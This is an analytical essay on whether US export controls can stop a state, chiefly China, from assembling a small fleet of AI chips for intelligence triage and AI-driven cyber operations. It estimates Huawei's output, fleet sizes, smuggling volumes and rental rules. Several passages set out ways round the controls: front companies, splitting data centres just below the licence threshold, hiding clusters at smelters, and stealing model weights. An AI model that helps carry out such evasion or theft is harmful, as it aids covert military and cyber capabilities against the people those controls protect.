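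In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said that capacity was too tight to meet even domestic demand, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026). The article also reports that Huawei's next large system will link 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488. Experts attribute the reduction to limited production and memory, though Huawei could also have had technical reasons for the smaller design.

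Huawei's first next-generation chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). An early launch doesn't guarantee many chips. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's first cluster of 950DTs started work only in mid-November. The cluster serves customers abroad and cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy about 5,000 chips at the 200,000 yuan per chip assumed for the 910C.

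A working figure of 200,000 domestic chips a year is probably too low. It leaves out the other versions of the 950, any 910Cs that Huawei still makes, and everything from its Chinese competitors. Official totals of computing capacity also suggest a higher number, since they rose by 595 exaFLOPS in the first half of 2026, the equivalent of nearly 800,000 910Cs. Some of that increase must be foreign hardware, or chips that companies had bought earlier and only just installed, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The low figure is still useful because it gives the largest plausible estimate of the state's share.

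At 200,000 chips a year, Huawei would need a century to make the 20 million in the example of 200 million workers. Its output may not cover current growth in use either. The monitored core grew by 75 trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2026, and serving that growth would take about 370,000 more 910Cs with R1, or 160,000 with heavy caching. Companies can cover some of the shortfall with better software and smaller models. 第一财经 describes a system called Mooncake that handles 75% more requests on the same hardware by using separate chips for reading prompts and writing responses. Huawei's tests of R1 also used separate chips for the two tasks.

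### The state's share

The table compares the low, central and high cases for the state's narrow uses with a domestic stock equal to 1.2 million 910Cs and a yearly output of 200,000 chips:

| Case | Model | Chips | Share of stock | Share of one year's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | R1 | 320 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Low | Typical frontier model | 960 | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Low | Cautious upper figure | 2,600 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
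| Central | R1 | 1,850 | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| Central | Typical frontier model | 5,500 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Central | Cautious upper figure | 14,800 | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| High | R1 | 11,800 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| High | Typical frontier model | 35,500 | 3.0% | 18% |
| High | Cautious upper figure | 95,000 | 7.9% | 48% |

The last column treats a 950DT as equal to a 910C, although its peak 8-bit speed is lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* gives 8 exaFLOPS for a system of 8,192 chips, so each chip has about half the peak speed of an H100, while a 910C has about three quarters. But the 950DT's speed in DeepSeek's live service suggests that, with eight input tokens per output token, it would do about 15% more work than a 910C, so the shares of output are slightly too high.

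In the central case, a state needs 5,500 chips to run a typical frontier model. Huawei makes 200,000 chips a year, so it produces that many in ten days. Even if Chinese companies have made only half as many chips as Zakaria estimates, 5,500 would be less than 1% of the total.

Individual companies already run far larger fleets. The chips at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia are equivalent to about 107,000 910Cs, almost twenty times the central fleet for a frontier model. Meituan trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business. Huawei has also shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, or almost three per customer, AsiaOne reports. If each system had 384 chips, the central R1 fleet would need five, making the state a somewhat larger customer than average.

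The state would take a noticeable share of chip output only if it widened the uses or stopped sharing chips. Assistants for 100,000 staff would raise the central fleet for a frontier model from 5,500 chips to 41,000, about a fifth of a year's output. Splitting the original fleet into small isolated sites would raise it to about 22,000 chips, or 11% of a year's output. In the most demanding row of the table, the state would take nearly half of a year's output and compete with DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance for chips.

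## Whether export controls can limit a small state fleet

If 5,500 Ascend 910Cs are enough for the narrow uses, and Huawei makes that many chips in ten days, export controls seem unable to stop China from building the fleet. The argument has four premises:

1. The fleet is small.
2. China's supply of domestic chips is many times larger.
3. The state can get its chips ahead of other customers.
4. Domestic chips run a frontier model well enough.

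If all four are true, controls can't prevent the narrow uses. They could still limit those uses, because even a service with all the chips it wants might have to run last year's model.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until it announced his resignation on 12 November 2026. In *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether more chips would let China train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies to attack American software. Huang replied that China had "already reached that threshold and beyond". He argued that a country with abundant energy and empty data centres can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also said that China's chips roughly match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and which developers used to train most of today's models.

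Huang had made a narrower claim on CNN in July 2025. He said that the Chinese military can't rely on American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time, and that China has plenty of computing power of its own (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*). Zhou Chenming, an analyst at a Beijing think tank, had said something similar in 2023. He told the South China Morning Post that most of the military's active weapons use much older kinds of chip and that, for large language models, China had developed substitutes (*New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*).

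Huang made these arguments while running a company that wants to sell chips in China, and his other positions fit its interests. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he says free Chinese models are good for the United States because they increase demand for chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, says Huang is "doubtless talking his agenda and book".

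Huang exaggerated Huawei's output when he told Patel that the company had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year. The highest estimate in the previous section is 805,000 Ascends for 2025. But even that is almost 150 times the central fleet for a frontier model, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exaggeration.

### Whether the fleet stays small

Patel objected that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. The earlier estimate for intrusions can show at what point chips would run short. The table assumes a typical frontier model of 2026, chips that are always busy, 20 agents on each network, and a yearly output of 200,000 domestic chips:

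| Agents | Networks attacked at once | Human operators on duty | Ascend 910Cs | Share of one year's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2–13 | 260 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 17–125 | 2,600 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 170–1,250 | 26,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 1,700–12,500 | 260,000 | 130% |

Huang is right about 10,000 agents and probably about 100,000. A million agents would take more than a year of Huawei's chip output, so export controls would limit an operation of that size. That operation would also need thousands of skilled operators, unless newer models can work with much less supervision.

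Growth in use could push a state toward those larger numbers. If planning support and cyber operations grew tenfold a year, as AI companies' token counts have, the central fleet for a frontier model would grow from 5,500 chips to about 41,000 in one year and 400,000 in two. This assumes that triage, which depends on how much material the service collects, stays the same. At current output, Huawei would need two years to make 400,000 chips.

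A state's specialist uses will probably grow more slowly than that, because a service can't multiply its planners and operators by ten every year. Each task also needs less chip time as the technology improves. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, gives the example of a task that once took 500 hours of chip time and now takes 100. If use grew tenfold while the chip time per task fell fivefold, the fleet would only need to double.

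In *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, responds to Huang's claim about a threshold. He doubts that a military ever has enough computing power, because armed forces, like companies, keep finding uses for more. That seems right for cyber operations, where defenders improve too and last year's capability loses value. It is less convincing for triage, because an intelligence service that can already read everything worth reading gains little from more chips. The fleet needed for what a state might do in 2026 is small, but by 2028 the state may want to do much more.

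### Who goes without

Chinese developers are already short of chips, so a state fleet might have to take some of theirs. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money was never the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". FDD calls computing power China's binding constraint. If the military takes chips from DeepSeek, the model it gets from the company a year later may be worse.

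The central fleet would take few chips from developers, since its 5,500 chips are about 3% of the 160,000 that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at one site. A fleet of 41,000 would equal about a quarter of that number, and developers would notice the loss.

A small fleet is hard to stop with export controls, and Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) helps explain why. It compares AI chips to production lines. A company with fewer lines can still make its flagship product, but it can't make as many products or serve as many customers. Heim puts the American share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, and argues that this gap limits how widely China can use AI more than whether it can complete any one priority project. He was writing about training runs, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to a fleet for the narrow uses, which is a much smaller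 project.

Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals are the wrong measure, because what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips to match the leading American laboratories. He estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but thought China could still gather 100,000 of them for one developer. The central fleet equals about 4,200 H100s, or 4% of a 100,000-chip cluster.

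Heim thinks leading in AI may mean using it across the whole economy, while Harithas thinks it means having the most advanced system. Both views imply that a determined government can find a few thousand chips. But Harithas expects China's strategy of concentrating chips to fail eventually, if training one model takes millions of them. That would limit the models China can build, though it could still run the ones it already had.

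Beijing has some ways to get computing capacity ahead of other customers. Harithas describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power much as a grid pools electricity. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) reports that officials are considering a state-run cloud to allocate capacity, after a building boom left many data centres underused. DeepSeek's request that officials press Huawei to deliver faster also suggests that the government can influence who gets chips.

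The state may not have to take chips from other users, because many may be idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, although the official utilisation figure for 2026 was 71.4%. Even if only 1% of the domestic stock were idle, that would be about 12,000 chips, twice the central fleet. But the idle chips might be hard to use, because many medium-sized Chinese data centres seem too unstable to serve AI models.

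A fleet this size would also be easy to hide. Harithas suggests that China could place large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where nobody would notice the extra power use. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the central fleet draws about 9 megawatts, while a large smelter uses hundreds. Foreign governments might therefore not know whether their controls had limited the fleet.

### Secrecy and software

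In the interview, Patel put Huawei's 910C at a half to a third of Nvidia's H200 and argued that slow memory would limit it. Huang answered that China can use twice as many chips. That is a good answer for a small fleet, and the estimates already use the 910C's measured speeds.

Secrecy requires more chips, because using small isolated sites would quadruple the central fleet to about 22,000. One or two shared data centres would avoid most of that increase, but a single breach could then expose everything in them.

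These objections are much stronger together. If a fleet had grown to 41,000 chips and isolation then quadrupled the number needed, it would take about 165,000 chips, more than four fifths of a year's output. The state would then have to cut back its plans or take most of the chips that DeepSeek and its competitors are waiting for.

Software bugs like the ones Yu had to patch mainly cause delays. Huang told Patel that models tuned for Nvidia's chips run worse on other hardware, and that moving them takes a lot of work. This helps his case for selling Nvidia chips in China, but it weakens his claim that the Chinese military doesn't need them. Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from several companies.

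The length of the delay depends on the model. A service that runs DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash can start from the code DeepSeek published for Huawei's newest chips. Engineers who received a stolen American model would have to write much of this code themselves. If they took six months, the delay would hardly matter for sorting documents, but it could ruin a cyber operation. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 so that other companies could fix the flaws the model had found, and a thief would want to use it before they finished.

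American export controls cause the delay only if the service would otherwise have used American chips. Huang says it wouldn't. Procurement documents suggest some units would, since McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a server with Nvidia H20s as recently as July 2025. But many of the documents require domestic technology, and an intelligence service has more reason than most to avoid foreign hardware.

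### Slower developers, weaker models

McFaul and Bresnick's main argument can hold even if all four premises are true. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. DeepSeek and others trained many of these models on American chips, and the military is adopting them. In one document, the military asks for a DeepSeek model to help control a group of unmanned vehicles, and in another for a model to use in "psychological attack" and propaganda. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that controls which slow the laboratories will eventually hold back the military too.

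This effect doesn't depend on the size of the state's fleet. A service with unlimited Huawei chips would still be worse off if the best model it could get were a year older. The difference could be large for cyber operations, judging by Mythos's ninetyfold lead in the Firefox tests.

A small fleet can also be inadequate if the state has only an older model. The cyber operations in the central case need about 1,300 chips with a typical frontier model. With a model trained on a tenth of the computing power, they would need about 32,000 at MIRI's ratio, or 16% of a year's output. Limits on training chips can therefore restrict an intelligence service even if it has enough chips for inference.

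However, the argument works only while the state depends on models from its own developers. If the state steals weights as good as they would have produced without the controls, it no longer matters how much the controls slowed the developers. Heim told ChinaTalk that training a model may take tens of thousands of chips but the result is just a file, and that anyone who gets the file can reduce or even bypass the need for those chips. He concluded that such leaks completely undermine American export controls.

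Openly published weights of the same quality would have the same effect as theft. For China this is a less likely way around export controls, because controls that slow DeepSeek also slow the open models that the Chinese military can download. The military could avoid depending on Chinese developers only if a developer outside China published an equally good model.

A state that relies on stolen models also has to keep stealing them, because the leading models improve quickly. Weights stolen in April 2026 would probably have been well behind the frontier by December. A state that managed only one theft would gradually return to relying on its own developers, unless they used the stolen model to catch up.

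Analysts agree less on how much the controls have slowed those developers. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others adapted through more efficient designs. But Schneider points out that finding more efficient designs takes computing power, and Patel credits the American lead in chips for Anthropic reaching Mythos first.

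Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones. Some of that gap would probably exist without export controls, because American companies have more money and started earlier. If controls caused all of it, they would set the Chinese military back by about half a year. That delay would hurt cyber operations, where each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed, but it would matter much less for triage, since a model as old as R1 can already sort documents.

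Schneider doubts that even a cyber lead gives much advantage for long, because he expects defenders to respond to models like Mythos with isolated networks and secure communications. If he is right, a six-month delay could deprive an attacker of most of the benefit, but the benefit would be smaller to begin with.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some chips also get past the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. This leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

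Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach the figure of 660,000. For the first, it started with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, to get about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

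The two methods agree, but this supports the estimate only modestly because some of the same cases appear in both. The detection rate is also a guess, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators catch 80% of smuggling, the total is far lower than if they catch 10%, and Epoch AI says it can't tell from the evidence which rate is closer to the truth.

This uncertainty hardly matters for a small fleet, because even the low end of the range is about 70 times the central estimate of the fleet needed to run a frontier model. A single order can be large enough to supply such a fleet. Epoch AI lists two brokers who reportedly handled 2,400 and 4,800 H100-equivalents. The larger quantity matches about 5,300 to 6,300 Ascend 910Cs, depending on whether the comparison uses measured or peak speed. Selling the chips is legal once they are in China.

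A security service might not trust smuggled chips with its most secret work, but if other buyers used them, more of Huawei's chips would be left for the service.

The US government has recently focused on rented chips. In May 2026, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States, Quartz (2026) reports. Data centres with other owners could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers those data centres too. The department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

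The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 1,000 Ascend 910Cs by peak speed. Data centres that work as one system are counted together, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

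A threshold of 760 H100s is low for a company training a frontier model but high for a security service. That many chips would cover the low case for the narrow uses with a typical frontier model, which takes 960 Ascend 910Cs. Six unconnected data centres just below the threshold would cover the central case. Other rules bar listed military users from access, so the service would need a front company.

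The state would probably prefer not to rent chips abroad. A foreign data centre's operator might inspect its work or cut off its access, and no intelligence service would want to store stolen weights or secret files there. Restricting foreign rentals could still affect the state's fleet indirectly. The chips that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad are equivalent to about 1.35 million Ascend 910Cs. If those companies lost a tenth of that capacity and turned to Huawei to replace it, they would want about 135,000 more 910Cs, and each chip the state took would be a greater loss to them.

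### States without their own accelerators

Export controls limit most states much more directly, because they have no domestic chips and must buy their whole fleet abroad, smuggle it or rent it. Huawei is only beginning to be an alternative. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers reported only one known deal to use its AI chips outside China, for 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. A cluster of Huawei's newest chips began serving customers abroad in November 2026. The low case with R1 requires the equivalent of about 240 H100s, and one Chinese dealer described orders of 200 to 300 chips as ordinary. The central case with R1 requires about 1,400, which would cost about $70 million at the brokers' prices in Epoch AI's report. A state under embargo could plausibly get either fleet, but it would have to smuggle again for every repair or expansion.

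### What each measure could reach

For China, different measures affect different parts of the problem:

| Measure | Central fleet of 5,500 domestic chips | Much larger state uses | Quality of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on finished chips | Almost no effect | Some, because companies compete for domestic chips | Slows developers' training |
| Limits on chipmaking tools and memory | Little effect for years | The strongest effect | Slows future training |
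| Rules on who may use a chip | Almost no effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Protecting weights | Doesn't change the number of chips | Doesn't change the number of chips | Prevents theft, but not the use of open or domestic models |

In 2022, when export controls still focused on particular users, CSET reported on 24 public contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it identified. CSET found that the United States had little ability to keep chips from particular users in China, because the military often bought finished systems from universities and private companies that the rules didn't cover. It proposed controls based on a chip's features instead, but warned that a complete embargo would alienate allies and damage the American chip industry.

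Later that year, Washington restricted sales of the most advanced chips to all of China but allowed sales of weaker ones. CSIS explains that those sales, together with limits on chipmaking tools, were meant to keep Chinese companies from producing alternatives. CSET had found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the 2020 contracts, but many recent military notices require domestic technology. A limit on American chips can't cover those purchases, whether it applies to particular users or to the whole country.

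The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 again relies partly on checking users. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), exporters must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that Nvidia could sell at most 890,000 chips under the rule and concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses them. The central fleet equals about one in 200 of those chips, so checks that stopped 99% of military use could still let the whole fleet through.

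Better enforcement against smuggling would face the same problem of scale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) examines proposals to verify the location of exported chips. Such a system might detect a diversion of 50,000 chips, but it would not cover chips from Huawei. The chip ban therefore affects a small domestic fleet mainly through its effect on the developers who train the models.

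Controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit a state's domestic chip production, which makes them the most powerful measure over several years. AI Frontiers argues that without them SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Schneider also considers them more important than chip sales, and complains that the Trump administration had done almost nothing to tighten them. He describes the MATCH Act, a bill that would apply the tool controls to all of China instead of only listed companies, restrict servicing of machines already there, and press allies to follow.

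Even so, export controls would be least able to stop a small fleet. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC makes its most advanced chips without EUV machines, the best tools for printing fine circuits. SMIC's process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips work. AEI warns that China could eventually produce such chips at scale. For now it can make small numbers of them, which is enough for the narrow uses. Even at 50% above the assumed price, the central fleet would cost only 1.65 billion yuan, or about $230 million.

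If tighter controls cut Huawei's output by nine tenths, to 20,000 chips a year, the central fleet would take more than a quarter of a year's production, but the state could also draw on the million or so chips already in the country. If a tenth of the fleet's chips failed each year, the state would need only 550 replacements annually. Assistants for 100,000 staff would take two years of the reduced output.

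Limits on high-bandwidth memory might constrain a small fleet sooner. Heim told ChinaTalk that they affect inference more than training, because inference needs more memory for the same amount of arithmetic. But in his 2025 article for RAND, he wrote that Chinese companies had stockpiled enough memory for the next few years after news of the coming restrictions leaked to them.

Better protection of model weights at American developers would not change the number of chips a state has, but it could deny the state the best model to run on them. It also makes chip controls more useful, since slowing Chinese developers achieves little if China's military can steal models those developers couldn't build. Heim thinks some security measures would not slow American developers' research.

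Chatham House proposes adding controls on who can use American models and what users can ask the models to do. These controls would help against groups like the one that Anthropic caught using Claude, but they can't affect a state that runs its own copy of a model. No security measure can recover weights that a state already has, or keep it from using the models that DeepSeek and Zhipu publish.
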